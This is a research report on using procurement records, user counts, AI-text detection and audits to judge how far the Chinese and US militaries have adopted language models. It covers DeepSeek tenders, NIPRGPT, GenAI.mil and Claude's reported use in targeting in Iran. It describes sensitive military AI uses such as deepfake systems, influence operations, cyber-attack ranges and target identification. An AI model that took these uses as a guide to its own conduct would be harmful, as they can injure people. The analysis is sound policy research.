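The later study covers the stage before an award. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years, using the same sorting method. They used GPT-4.1-mini to translate the requests and extract the details, then read a large subset and checked the translations against the Chinese. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and left most requests for robots, vehicles, chips and training for later reports.

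One Chinese military unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. Another wanted an "intelligent deepfake system" with a searchable library of fake samples, drawing on material in at least ten languages. Other requests were for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet and for tools that recover deleted data from phones. Many requests concerned finding submarines and tracking satellites, which the researchers see as an effort to offset American strengths.

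A smaller group of tenders clearly involves language models. One unit asked for an LLM to gather "cognitive domain information" from across the internet, apparently to work out how to influence particular people or groups. The US Air Force's 2024 research topic on forecasting a population's opinions had a similar aim.

The total of 9,000 is not a count of AI purchases, let alone generative AI ones. The researchers say they erred on the side of inclusion where the text was vague. Requests for network security seldom mentioned AI techniques, and those for tracking satellites were so short that "algorithm" might mean ordinary orbital calculations. The word 目标, which appears in several titles, can mean a target or an object that a sensor has detected. The researchers didn't count requests by technique or military task, because many were too vague or covered several at once.

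Other search terms give a very different total. Datenna searched for "smart" and "intelligence" and flagged 1,617 tenders since 2020, fewer than a fifth of CSET's total, even though Datenna's search covered a much longer period. Those terms would also match "smart classroom" and "smart campus", which CSET excludes.

CSET's definition also excludes medical systems, which is a gap for anyone interested in LLMs. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), an agency story that the site ChinaTechNews reworked with AI, reports that the PLA has sought AI for writing medical records and supporting clinical decisions. The US Defense Health Agency's purchases suggest that hospital paperwork is a natural early use for chatbots, so CSET's method may miss some of the PLA's routine uses.

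### Notices that name a language model

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and anyone can download both models. By February, PLA and defence industry buyers were naming the company in procurement documents, according to *Artificial Eyes*, Haver's 2025 study for the security company Recorded Future. Cheung and Lau published their Jamestown study in October. Reuters published a review of tenders, patents and papers the same month, which the Taipei Times carried. In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick described some of the notices that CSET had since collected in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

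| Source | Period | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haver | To late May 2025 | References to DeepSeek, including repeats of the same document | Over 150 |
| Cheung and Lau | About six months of 2025 | Distinct documents calling for tools based on DeepSeek | "Dozens" |
| Reuters, in the Taipei Times | 2025, to October | Tenders seen by Reuters that indicated DeepSeek | 12, against one for Alibaba's Qwen |
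| McFaul and Bresnick | About three years | Selected examples | Five naming DeepSeek, no total |

These counts are compatible because the larger ones include duplicates or documents that Reuters had not seen. They aren't fully independent, because Jamestown gave Reuters its study before publication. Reuters could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had used, or Cheung's claim that the PLA was turning to contractors who use only Chinese hardware. Nor could it confirm whether all the products in the documents had been built.

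The few dozen documents naming DeepSeek are more fairly compared with other AI-related requests than with all 25,000 notices a day, most of which presumably have nothing to do with software. CSET's collection has about 375 AI-related requests a month for 2023 and 2024, or 2,250 in six months. If the rate was similar in 2025, notices naming DeepSeek made up between 1% and 4% of AI-related requests.

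The ratio of DeepSeek to Qwen mentions in tenders is weak evidence of which model the PLA uses more. Both models are free to download, so a unit with its own computers can install either one without publishing a notice. It publishes one when it needs servers or a contractor to build the model into something else. DeepSeek was also famous in early 2025, and some officials may have named it when any good model would have done. By January 2026, the PLA was looking for servers that could run both models for a command system, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

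The CSET examples show the intended uses more clearly. In August 2025, one unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system to translate, extract information, answer questions, draft documents, and analyse flight paths and images. Another wanted DeepSeek in the command system for a group of unmanned vehicles. A third request was for a DeepSeek model to work with "psychological attack" and propaganda systems. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui province advertised for a cyber range, a network on which staff practise attack and defence, that could connect to "DeepSeek and other large models". The unit was asking for compatibility, which is not evidence that it was buying DeepSeek.

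Haver was the most cautious about what to count. Chinese buyers often write "large model" (大模型), which need not be generative, so Haver counted such a reference only when other evidence confirmed that the model was. Haver found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in procurement records, but only three likely cases of buying or seeking it for intelligence work. Another fifteen were plausible, but the documents contained too little detail about the model, the data or the use.

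One of the three is doubtful. In August 2024, a research institute of the state shipbuilding group asked for a tool that supported an "OpenAI interface". Haver infers that the institute was probably seeking OpenAI's technology. But many other companies' models, including DeepSeek's, accept requests in OpenAI's format, so the phrase may refer only to a technical standard.

Another case is the best documented in any of these studies. In November 2024, a body that was probably part of the PLA requested a generative AI system to spot "early signs and related signals" of infectious disease in online data. The PLA's disease control centre very likely supervised the project. Bidding results the next month ranked the Beijing firm Zhongke Wenge first. Probasco and colleagues quote an almost identically worded request, so two teams probably found the same notice separately. The evidence goes as far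 as a likely purchase, though of a public health tool.

McFaul and Bresnick promised a CSET study of the PLA's language model purchases, which would be the first large count to separate language models from other AI. The study was not among the newest titles on CSET's *Reports* page in October 2026, and no published version has turned up since.

### Experiments or adoption

Most of the requests that Probasco and colleagues studied had small budgets, and many gave the supplier only three to six months. They infer that the PLA is trying out many ideas quickly and does not expect each one to succeed. The award data fit this, since the 2,090 awards with a published price averaged about $256,000, a little more than the US Navy pays for Phase I and much less than AFWERX's limit for Phase II.

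Small budgets and short deadlines would also fit purchases of finished products. A supplier can install a downloaded model on a server in weeks, so a unit that wants only that has no reason to allow a year. Many notices also require bidders to have operated for at least three years, which seems a poor fit for a military looking for new ideas, although Probasco and colleagues found exceptions.

More seriously, the public notices are not a representative sample of PLA buying. They exclude classified work, and CSET found no requests for major weapons among them. The small budgets may therefore reflect which contracts the PLA is willing to advertise. If a trial goes well, the next contract may be invitation-only, so a successful project could disappear from the public record just as adoption begins, and a researcher might conclude that it had failed.

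Maintenance contracts would help show which systems were installed, because a military is unlikely to pay to maintain one that never was. But CSET's keyword list marks titles containing "maintenance" as unrelated to AI, so these notices stay in the data only if GPT-4.1-mini classified them differently and a person overruled the list. Searching for maintenance, upgrades and user training for products that appeared in earlier awards could provide better evidence of use than new requests do.

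PLA researchers' writing suggests that some of them are still unconvinced by DeepSeek's models. Cheung and Lau cite experts at the army's artillery and air defence academy who consider R1 too large for small unmanned vehicles. They think V3 fits better but reasons less deeply and sometimes gives unstable results, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Others support wide use of the models, and this disagreement is some evidence that the PLA was still evaluating them in 2025.

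CSET's wording has become stronger. In February 2026, Probasco and colleagues wrote that the requests "do not reveal whether the proposals produced workable solutions that were adopted". In April, McFaul and Bresnick wrote that the PLA "is actively adopting" commercial language models, though they also said they could not make comprehensive claims about adoption. The earlier wording is better supported, because nearly all the published examples are requests and only a few are awards.

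### The missing originals

The requests used in *China's Military AI Wish List* are no longer online. Probasco and colleagues do not cite individual notices because of this and because the material is sensitive, but they invite readers to contact them with questions. In its footnotes for tenders, Recorded Future states only that its analysts hold the documents. It can therefore be hard to confirm even the date of a quoted notice.

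McFaul and Bresnick date the Anhui notice for the cyber range to March 2025 and quote its requirements for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on Chinese AI in November 2026 (House Homeland Security Committee 2026), and IANS reports that it cites a notice of 10 July with the same two phrases. The unit may have reissued its tender, two units may have copied the same text, or somebody may have got a date wrong. Comparing the two original notices would probably settle the question quickly, but without them a reader might count one project twice.

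Readers can still do some checking by searching for the awards' Chinese titles on the commercial sites that copy Chinese tenders. McFaul and colleagues print the titles of many awards, and Haver prints those of the three likely intelligence purchases. Researchers starting now should save each notice to a public web archive on the day they find it. Haver did this for company web pages and newspaper articles but not for the tenders.

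If researchers think some documents are too sensitive to publish, they could let an outside team privately check a random sample and report how many notices matched the researchers' descriptions. This would also provide the accuracy figure that both CSET studies lack.

Anyone who knows that foreign analysts read the notices could also plant false ones. This seems unlikely for most notices, because real companies prepare bids in response. A single sensational request with no award or second source deserves more suspicion.

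### The notices in the debate over chip exports

The studies have come up in Congress mainly in the debate over whether American companies should sell advanced AI chips to China. In December 2025, the Trump administration opened a way to license exports of Nvidia's H200 chip. The following April, as a House committee prepared to discuss tighter controls, McFaul and Bresnick argued that the PLA benefits from American chips both by seeking them directly and by using Chinese models trained on them.

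The notices are good evidence that some PLA units want advanced US-designed chips. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s, which the United States barred from export to China in 2022. In July 2024, a unit asked for cloud computing from a supplier that could offer Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips. CSET has found hundreds of requests for advanced US-designed hardware since 2023. These requests weaken the claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips, since some units evidently planned to.

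The notices don't show whether the units received the chips. Sixteen H100s would fill two standard servers, enough to run a large model but far too few to train a leading one. Nvidia told Reuters that small numbers of old chips enable nothing new, and many PLA notices require Chinese technology. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot assess the scale of the PLA's use. Datenna reports no significant drop in the PLA's AI chip buying after the 2022 controls, but the terms it cites include "NPU", a term Huawei also uses for its own AI chips.

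Their argument about models is stronger because it doesn't depend on the military obtaining any chips. If Chinese companies build better models with American hardware, the PLA can use those models too. The tenders support one step of this argument, that the PLA wants commercial models, but they can't show whether export limits would slow the companies down, which is the main point in dispute. Zhipu, another leading Chinese developer, reportedly trains models on Huawei chips.

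Export limits would also leave the Chinese military other ways to use American AI. The laboratory that sought H100s in May 2025 wanted them to run "DeepSeek-70B", which is probably a version of Meta's freely available Llama that DeepSeek retrained on answers from its own model. Chinese military researchers have also trained systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents (*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, AsiaOne, 2026).

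The House committees' report deals mainly with the spread of Chinese models through the American economy, and the committees' Republican chairmen want to keep those models out of federal contract work. One of the procurement notices it cites, from October 2024, called for Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network. This is evidence of the PLA's interest in GLM, but Zhipu need not have been involved, because some GLM models are free to download. The State Department told Reuters that DeepSeek has "willingly provided" support to the Chinese military. Tenders that name DeepSeek's models are not proof that the company agreed to help, because those models can also be downloaded, but the department may have other evidence.

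## Checking the record against uses known from other sources

The Chinese notices can't be tested against actual use because outsiders know too little about what PLA units use. In the United States, officials, companies and journalists have disclosed several military uses of generative AI without relying on procurement records, so a test is possible. For each of these uses, a researcher can look for the earliest related contract and ask whether its record could have revealed the use before it was publicly reported.

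### Seven known uses and the contracts behind them

The table lists the contracts most likely to have supported each use, since the records rarely show this for certain. Contract dates are signing dates, except for NIPRGPT, where the date is when the contract took effect.

| Known use | First news | Earliest related contract | What its public record identified | Came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
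| NIPRGPT, the Air Force chatbot | June 2024 | July 2025, testing tools | The chatbot | News |
| Army Enterprise LLM Workspace | May 2025 | January 2025, Ask Sage | The seller and "generative AI" | Contract |
| GenAI.mil | December 2025 | July 2025, Google | The model's maker | Contract |
| Claude on classified networks | November 2024 | May 2024, Palantir (Maven) | Neither model nor maker | Contract |
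| OpenAI on classified networks | February 2026 | June 2025, OpenAI | The model's maker | Contract |
| LLMs in the Maven Smart System | July 2025 | May 2024, Palantir (Maven) | Neither model nor maker | Contract |
| Claude in the Iran campaign | March 2026 | May 2024, Palantir (Maven) | Neither model nor maker | Contract |

The contract came before the news in six of the seven cases, but the records were less useful than that suggests. Palantir's Maven contract accounts for three of the six, and only the records for Ask Sage, Google and OpenAI identified a seller or model maker before the news broke. In all seven cases, the records failed to identify a specific model or what military staff would do with it. The Maven entry did not mark the contract as AI, and nothing in it would have led a reader in May 2024 to expect that Claude would be used.

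The clearest miss is NIPRGPT, which the Air Force Research Laboratory launched as an experiment on 10 June 2024, according to its *Department of the Air Force launches NIPRGPT*. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* explains that companies and the laboratory assembled it from commercial tools, so there must have been a contract. But the earliest record found that names the chatbot is Starbridge's copy of a description for LLM evaluation tools, which took effect on 22 July 2025. With the 90-day hold, that record would have become public around 20 October, about ten weeks before the Air Force shut the chatbot down.

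That record is probably for the research contract described in Arize AI's *Arize’s AI and agent engineering tools will be adapted*, because the work matches. The contract is worth about $1.2 million a year. Earlier contracts may appear under the name Dark Saber, the laboratory platform that included NIPRGPT, or under a description too general to recognise.

Whether the procurement record came before the news of the Army's Workspace depends on which news counts. The Army signed the Ask Sage contract in January 2025, so the record would have become public about three weeks before the Workspace launched in May. But Ask Sage (2024) had announced the previous September, more than four months before the contract, that its software was running on the Army's cloud with 400 accounts. The company also called the Army the first service to implement generative AI, although NIPRGPT had gained about 80,000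 users in the three months before the announcement. A seller's announcement can therefore be good evidence that a product is in place but wrong about its importance.

The GenAI.mil row is the least certain. Google's July 2025 agreement is consistent with the platform's launch with Gemini five months later, but the record of that agreement contains no reference to a platform for the whole workforce, and the money may have come through another contract.

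The best evidence for use in operations comes from the press. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report from March 2026 that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification", despite a ban on Anthropic's services. Kane and Chaudhry describe the same use, though they may rely on the same reporting. In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, told reporters that the department had moved Maven off Anthropic's models "months ago", which confirms that Claude was in Maven but not what Central Command did with it.

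Even the supplier may not know how the military has used its tools. When Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know. Officials write an award record when they sign the contract, so it could hardly show whether the tools were used in a later strike.

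The score of six in seven is not an estimate of how often procurement records precede the news, because the known uses are not a random sample. Most are large projects that officials wanted to publicise or journalists thought worth pursuing. The table omits unpublicised uses such as a clerk's office subscribing to a chatbot. The test also leaves out uses that only the records revealed, such as Cyber Command's agreement with OpenAI, so it understates the records' value for finding such uses. It is also much easier to find a contract after learning the product's name.

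Some uses may never produce an award record. The U.S. Army's *Army launches pilot to explore generative AI for acquisition activities* (2024) announced a trial of a generative AI tool for acquisition staff that an industry partner had developed "at no cost to the Army". A researcher who searched for the pilot's contract might find nothing, even if hundreds of people were using the tool.

### What became of the alarming documents

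Researchers can also run the test by starting with documents that caused alarm and tracing what happened next. The best known are wish lists from US special operations forces, which The Intercept reported in 2023 and 2024. The earlier one included deepfake technology for influence operations, and the later one included software to create convincing fake social media users.

These lists are evidence only of stated interest. Finding no matching award would prove little, because Special Operations Command reports some of its research to Congress only in classified form.

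Other alarming documents have left slightly more of a trail:

- The Air Force's research topic on forecasting a population's opinions had no confirmed customer when it came out, and no matching contract has turned up.
- The clause asking OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates" shows what the Pentagon wanted, but OpenAI says it rejected the wording.
- Africa Command's paper on OpenAI's tools led to an approved purchase through Microsoft.

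Africa Command's paper is the only one of these with public evidence of a purchase, and none has public evidence of use. Africa Command's paper also comes from later in the buying process than the others, when the command had already picked a supplier.

Ordinary requests can also take a long time to produce anything. In June 2025, the Air Force asked companies about AI that would work inside Microsoft Office. SAM Daily's *AFLCMC/HNI Artificial Intelligence (AI) Capabilities* (2025) shows that the Air Force office published two batches of answers to questions, which suggests that companies took the request seriously. More than a year later, a US official complained to Vincent that they couldn't have GenAI.mil "inside my inbox". The official may not work for the Air Force, and the Air Force may have bought a different product. But anyone who took the request as evidence that airmen already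 had AI in their email could easily have been wrong.

### Five errors and their signs

Both tests turn up the same errors in reading procurement records.

| Error | Warning sign | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wish read as use | "Sources sought", future tense, no supplier | Air Force request about AI in Office | A matching award, then evidence of access |
| Ceiling read as spending | A round sum, "up to" | Ask Sage's $49 million ceiling, with nothing obligated at first | Obligations, with the date of the copy |
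| Access read as reliance | "Available to", or a count of everyone who ever logged in | GenAI.mil's "3 million" users | How often people use it, and for what |
| Silence read as absence | A conclusion that rests on an empty search | NIPRGPT's first 13 months | Free trials, resellers, classified work, the 90-day hold |
| Old contract read as current | An end date in the future but no recent orders or changes | Anthropic's 2025 agreement | Later news about the product |

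Even the companies involved can easily confuse access with use. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (9 February 2026) describes the platform as "used by 3 million civilian and military personnel", but that is roughly the number of people who could log in. Nearly three months later, the Pentagon put the number who had ever used it at 1.3 million.

OpenAI's announcement also came long before ChatGPT was available on GenAI.mil. In June, Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported a new date in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*, but ChatGPT did not go live on the platform until 31 August, almost seven months after OpenAI's post. Officials had also said in December 2025 that Claude would soon join GenAI.mil, but Vincent reports that the dispute with Anthropic derailed those plans. A researcher who dated access from these announcements would have the wrong date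 for ChatGPT and would wrongly record Claude as available.

### How the Anthropic dispute made the records out of date

Anthropic's two-year agreement with the Pentagon dates from July 2025 and would run until about July 2027. By late 2026, the Pentagon had spent months removing Claude, but a reader who found the agreement in a database then might conclude that the military was still using the model.

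The two sides fell out in early 2026 over a follow-up deal for classified networks. Anthropic wanted the contract to prohibit use of its software for domestic spying and autonomous weapons, but the department insisted on being able to use it for "all lawful purposes". The department then designated the company a supply chain risk and ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from national security systems. On 10 September, Michael said that "about 90%" of the move to other suppliers was complete and that the rest would be done by the end of the month.

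Palantir's Maven record is as misleading as Anthropic's, because changing the model inside the platform requires no new award. Michael said Maven's users had since tried newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok much faster. He also called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". That remark is better evidence of reliance than any award record, but he made it only after the dispute had forced the department to change suppliers.

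A ban does not necessarily end use. Central Command reportedly used Claude in Iran despite the ban. Six months after the designation, Michael said the transition was about 90% complete, but he did not say whether that meant systems, users or amount of work. The department was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, so he had a reason to present the change as easy.

The legal position could change again. In late August, a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally in making one designation. On 25 September, an appeals court upheld a separate designation made under a different law, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. Anyone writing about Claude in the US military should therefore date each claim and use evidence from around that date.

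NIPRGPT shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Arize AI's research contract was to last 12 months. If it began in July 2025, as Starbridge's record suggests, it would have run for more than six months after the chatbot it was meant to improve had ended.

### What the user counts measure

Unlike award records, official user counts can show access and sometimes routine use. GenAI.mil has the most detailed public counts, but they are inconsistent.

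The total number of GenAI.mil users rose from 1.3 million at the start of May 2026 (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*) to almost 1.7 million two months later (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). On 22 September, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, again put the total at 1.7 million. He said about half a million of those users seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). But in the same week, another senior official said GenAI.mil had seen more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

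The service can't have had more users in one week than in its whole history. Mazol's total may have been out of date, since it was almost the same as the early July figure. The weekly figure may also count visits instead of people, so someone who logged in on five days would count five times. Until the Pentagon explains the difference, the most useful number is half a million frequent users, about one in six of the workforce, because it measures regular use rather than logins.

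Press reports can make the counts less reliable. In June, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) described the 1.5 million as daily users. If that were right, daily use would have fallen by two-thirds by September, even as the Pentagon added more models. The 1.5 million far more likely counted everyone who had used the platform at least once.

Constantin's article also starts from the wrong baseline. It gives 80,000 as the number of users when GenAI.mil launched in December 2025, but Mazol used that figure for the start of the second Trump administration, 11 months earlier. By December, more than 700,000 people across the department had used NIPRGPT alone, according to the Air Force. So the number of people who had tried a military chatbot roughly doubled in GenAI.mil's first six months. The nearly twentyfold rise in the headline comes mostly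 from the misdated baseline.

A count of frequent users doesn't show that the tool helps. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring in work unless they have "run it through AI at least once," so everyone on that team will count as a user whether or not the model improved anything. Another official pays for Claude at home and gets as much done there in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems.

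The same official said it was impossible to build agents on GenAI.mil, although a senior official had announced months earlier that staff had created 100,000 of them. The two officials may mean different things by "agent". Most of the 100,000 could be saved sets of instructions for a chatbot, which are much simpler than software that can act in other programs.

The Pentagon probably has better usage data. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said in September that a shortage of computing capacity scared him and that the department needed to match models to tasks to cut costs. His office can hardly do that without knowing how much computing each part of the department uses. Monthly token totals by command would show far more than login counts, and a researcher could request them under FOIA.

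### Asking the users

Surveys can reveal how people use a tool, even one that another organisation bought. The Army's Project Athena asked personnel about their daily use of the Air Force's NIPRGPT, the Army's own CamoGPT and other models. Gabriel Chiulli, a senior Army technology official, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Army Blocks Air Force's AI Program Over Data Security Concerns*) that some answers worried him because they suggested a risk to Army data. On 17 April 2025, he blocked NIPRGPT on Army networks.

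Nobody could have learned from the award records that soldiers relied on NIPRGPT. The Air Force had paid for it and let the other services use it for free, so a search for Army purchases would have missed this use. The survey also changed policy, which suggests that the Army trusted the answers.

But surveys can also be unreliable, because people may not admit to breaking rules or remember how often they use a chatbot, and those who like the technology may be more likely to reply. Chiulli thought that soldiers would use anything helpful "whether or not they're supposed to use it", so people are least likely to report some of the most interesting uses. Outsiders also depend on the military to release the results, and the public has mostly heard about Project Athena from officials.

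Chiulli said another reason for the block was that the Army wanted to keep records of what people typed into chatbots so that it could answer FOIA requests. If the Army keeps these records, they could one day show use more directly than any contract, although officials would probably withhold many of them.

### Looking for AI-written text

In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) tried to measure government use of AI without asking the government. They looked for signs of AI-written text in 3,068 public documents from ten US and Chinese sources, comparing documents from 2021, before chatbots were widely available, with others from 2024 to April 2026. They used Pangram, a commercial detector that splits a document into passages, classifies each one and returns the fraction classified as AI-written.

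The fraction was close to zero for every source in 2021. By 2026, it averaged 5% across the four US sources and 7% across the six Chinese ones, and four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant signal.

| Source | Documents from 2026 | Average share flagged as AI-written | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 35 | 10% | 4–17% |
| News from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | 13 | 8% | 0–20% |
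| China's internet regulator | 100 | 13% | 7–19% |
| China's science ministry | 42 | 11% | 2–21% |

The other two US sources, White House science policy news and AI-related notices in the government's official journal, showed no sign of AI writing, so the US average rests entirely on the two military sources, which are a small base. The DARPA result could come from a single article written wholly by AI among the 13, and its interval reaches zero. The *Military Review* result is more solid, but its essays are mostly by serving officers and defence researchers writing under their own names. How they write for publication may differ from how a headquarters writes orders.

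Atkinson and O'Bryan distinguish "stated" adoption, which they associate with procurement records and official inventories, from "revealed" behaviour, the traces left by actual use. The distinction is useful, especially because the Defense Department is exempt from the rule that makes US agencies publish lists of their AI uses. But it slightly undervalues contract records. An office that has paid for a year of tokens has gone beyond a wish list and revealed something about its priorities, even if nobody uses the tokens.

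Text detection and contract records have almost opposite strengths. Text detection can show that people are writing with AI, but not which model they used, whether their office had approved it, or whether they asked it for a draft or only for help with grammar. It also can't detect AI use in classified documents or in work that produces no published text, such as analysing images or choosing targets.

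Atkinson and O'Bryan acknowledge most of these limits. They also warn that writers can evade detectors and that Pangram has had little independent testing on Chinese text. Pangram partly funded the study, which is another reason to repeat it with a different detector. Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest running the test every month on a fixed set of sources and following up any change with closer reading or a procurement search.

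In *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, Hale (2026) reports that officials say staff are using GenAI.mil for the reports the department owes Congress. Some of these reports are public, and they go back to well before ChatGPT, so a researcher could measure the share of AI-written text year by year. A jump after December 2025 would support the officials' account, but it would not show that the text came from GenAI.mil, because staff could have used the Army's Workspace or a chatbot at home.

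## Judging what the record shows about oversight

Most US agencies have to publish a list of their AI uses every year, but the Defense Department does not. Disclosure rules and procurement records show what the public can find out, not whether anyone oversees military AI. To learn what auditors, officials and members of Congress can see, a researcher has to read their reports and letters.

### Which disclosure rules reach the military

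The main public list of government AI uses is an annual inventory run by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. FedScoop reported about 3,600 uses in 2025, up nearly 70% in a year. GovExec (2026) reported a 105% rise from 1,757, which gives about the same 2025 total, so FedScoop probably used a later, larger figure for 2024. Neither total includes any Pentagon uses.

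The inventory would give researchers much of the information they now look for in contract records. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) tells agencies to report the problem each use is meant to solve, the supplier, and whether the use is planned, on trial, running or retired. For running uses with a large effect on people's rights or safety, agencies must also report whether they tested the system first, whether anyone independent reviewed it, and whether it has a fail-safe.

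The Pentagon's exemption comes from the Advancing American AI Act, which Congress passed as part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2023. Ending the exemption would reveal only a limited amount, because OMB also leaves out AI that is part of a "national security system", whichever agency runs it. Under the civilian rules, the Pentagon would probably list its help-desk and personnel tools but still omit Claude's use in Maven.

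The Biden White House addressed those systems separately in its *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which required department heads to issue guidance to their agencies on managing the risks. The Pentagon's priorities have changed since then, so the framework is not good evidence of current practice.

One of OMB's reporting rules does cover the Pentagon. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a minimum safety practice for a particular use, for example because the practice would unacceptably hold up critical operations. OMB exempts only the intelligence agencies from reporting these waivers. The Pentagon therefore had to publish a summary of any active waiver, and the reason for it, by 3 April 2026. If the use was secret, the Pentagon still had to publish the number of practices waived.

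CDAO's *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024) reported that the office had no waivers. That could mean that the department followed every required practice, or that it had not yet identified the AI uses the practices applied to. CDAO was still identifying those uses at the time.

The public can see a database entry for an other transaction agreement (OTA), but not the agreement itself. The Pentagon also reports to Congress on these agreements, but GAO recommended in September 2025 that it report the data "fully and accurately" and identify which consortium members do the work. The recommendation was still open in January 2026.

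The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers a narrower group of systems. The January 2023 version applies to weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must review most new weapons of this kind before development and again before fielding. In the authorisation act for fiscal 2024, Congress required the department to notify the defence committees when it changes the directive. The act for fiscal 2025 requires periodic reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029.

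These rules probably don't cover the most sensitive known use of an LLM, Central Command's reported use of Claude for "target identification" in Iran. A model that suggests targets to an analyst is not an autonomous weapon if a person decides on each strike, so this use could fall outside both the senior review and the reports to Congress.

### What auditors have been able to see

Some people with authority can see military AI use, so the claim that nobody can is wrong as it stands. For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026), auditors reviewed a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities at the Defense Department. They chose four for close study, read the contracts and interviewed the officials in charge.

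The auditors learned things that no award record contains. The Air Force told them that it had supported the development of a chatbot through a "partnership intermediary agreement" with a nonprofit, the Wright Brothers Institute. The chatbot was almost certainly NIPRGPT, one of the four activities in the study. The use of this agreement helps explain why a search of ordinary contracts finds no early record naming NIPRGPT.

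Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs the part of Maven that analyses imagery, acknowledged that the department had first funded Maven without well-defined or documented requirements, to get the technology quickly. As a result, they could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliverables. They were adding performance requirements before awarding the next contracts.

The DoD Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) lists a joint evaluation, dated 10 February 2026, of how the same agency had integrated Maven. The joint evaluation's report is classified, so outsiders know that the evaluation took place but not what it found or whether it covered language models.

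The department's own view of its AI use seems incomplete, though. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026) cites a CDAO figure of 378 use cases for AI of every kind across the department as of February. The Department of Health and Human Services, which is far smaller, reported 447 active uses in the civilian inventory. The Pentagon may be counting whole programmes where civilian agencies count individual uses, or it may be missing many uses. For the same reason, the rise from "over 200" activities to 378 use cases is not a measure of growth.

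GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found that the Defense Department's first AI inventory left out classified work, and recommended a plan for producing a complete one. GAO now lists that recommendation as "implemented" because the Pentagon gave OMB a plan with milestones. The label means that a plan exists, though a reader could easily take it to mean that the inventory is complete.

The table lists the main audits of how the Pentagon manages and buys AI. Most of them cover all AI, not only generative AI.

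| Date | Auditor | Problem found | What became of the recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GAO | AI inventory left out classified work | Six of seven carried out; the last expected by April 2027 |
| June 2023 | GAO | No department-wide guidance on buying AI | All four listed as open, with status notes from 2023–24 |
| November 2024 | Inspector general | AI policy documents two years late | One closed, one still open in June 2026 |
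| September 2025 | GAO | Incomplete data on OTAs | Both open in January 2026 |
| April 2026 | GAO | No systematic record of lessons from AI purchases | The Pentagon's one open in July 2026 |
| October 2026 | GAO | Responsible AI council without defined roles; posts unfilled | Pentagon agreed to both |

The Pentagon agreed with every GAO recommendation in the table that was addressed to it, so the difficulty has been in carrying them out. GAO cannot force the department to act. In October 2026, GAO asked Congress to consider directing the department to act on GAO's earlier AI recommendations.

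The department's AI charter shows how slow this can be. According to the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), the charter defining the CDAO's role was due by June 2022. Officials blamed the delay on the amount of coordination needed and a shortage of staff. The office issued the charter in November 2024. It was out of date nine months later, when the department moved the CDAO from reporting directly to the deputy defence secretary to reporting to the research and engineering chief. Officials expect to finish the revised version by April 2027.

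The published audits also don't seem to have examined in detail the CDAO's four agreements with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, which a reader might most want audited. The inspector general set out to examine how the CDAO buys AI as well as how it makes policy, but dropped the buying half because the policy documents were in such poor shape. Within eight months, the CDAO had signed the four agreements. GAO's April 2026 audit covered the most publicised purchases of that year only "to a lesser extent" than the rest.

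Congress can ask for more, and often does. Its members or committees requested all five GAO audits in the table, several through reports that accompany defence authorisation bills. But a member may still lack basic documents, as Senator Elizabeth Warren's request for the text of the May agreements shows.

### Whether the projects follow the Pentagon's own rules

The Pentagon calls its approach to safe and trustworthy AI "Responsible AI". It consists of ethical principles from 2020, six general tenets from 2021 and a plan from 2022 with 64 tasks. The CDAO writes the guidance, and the services and agencies are supposed to carry it out.

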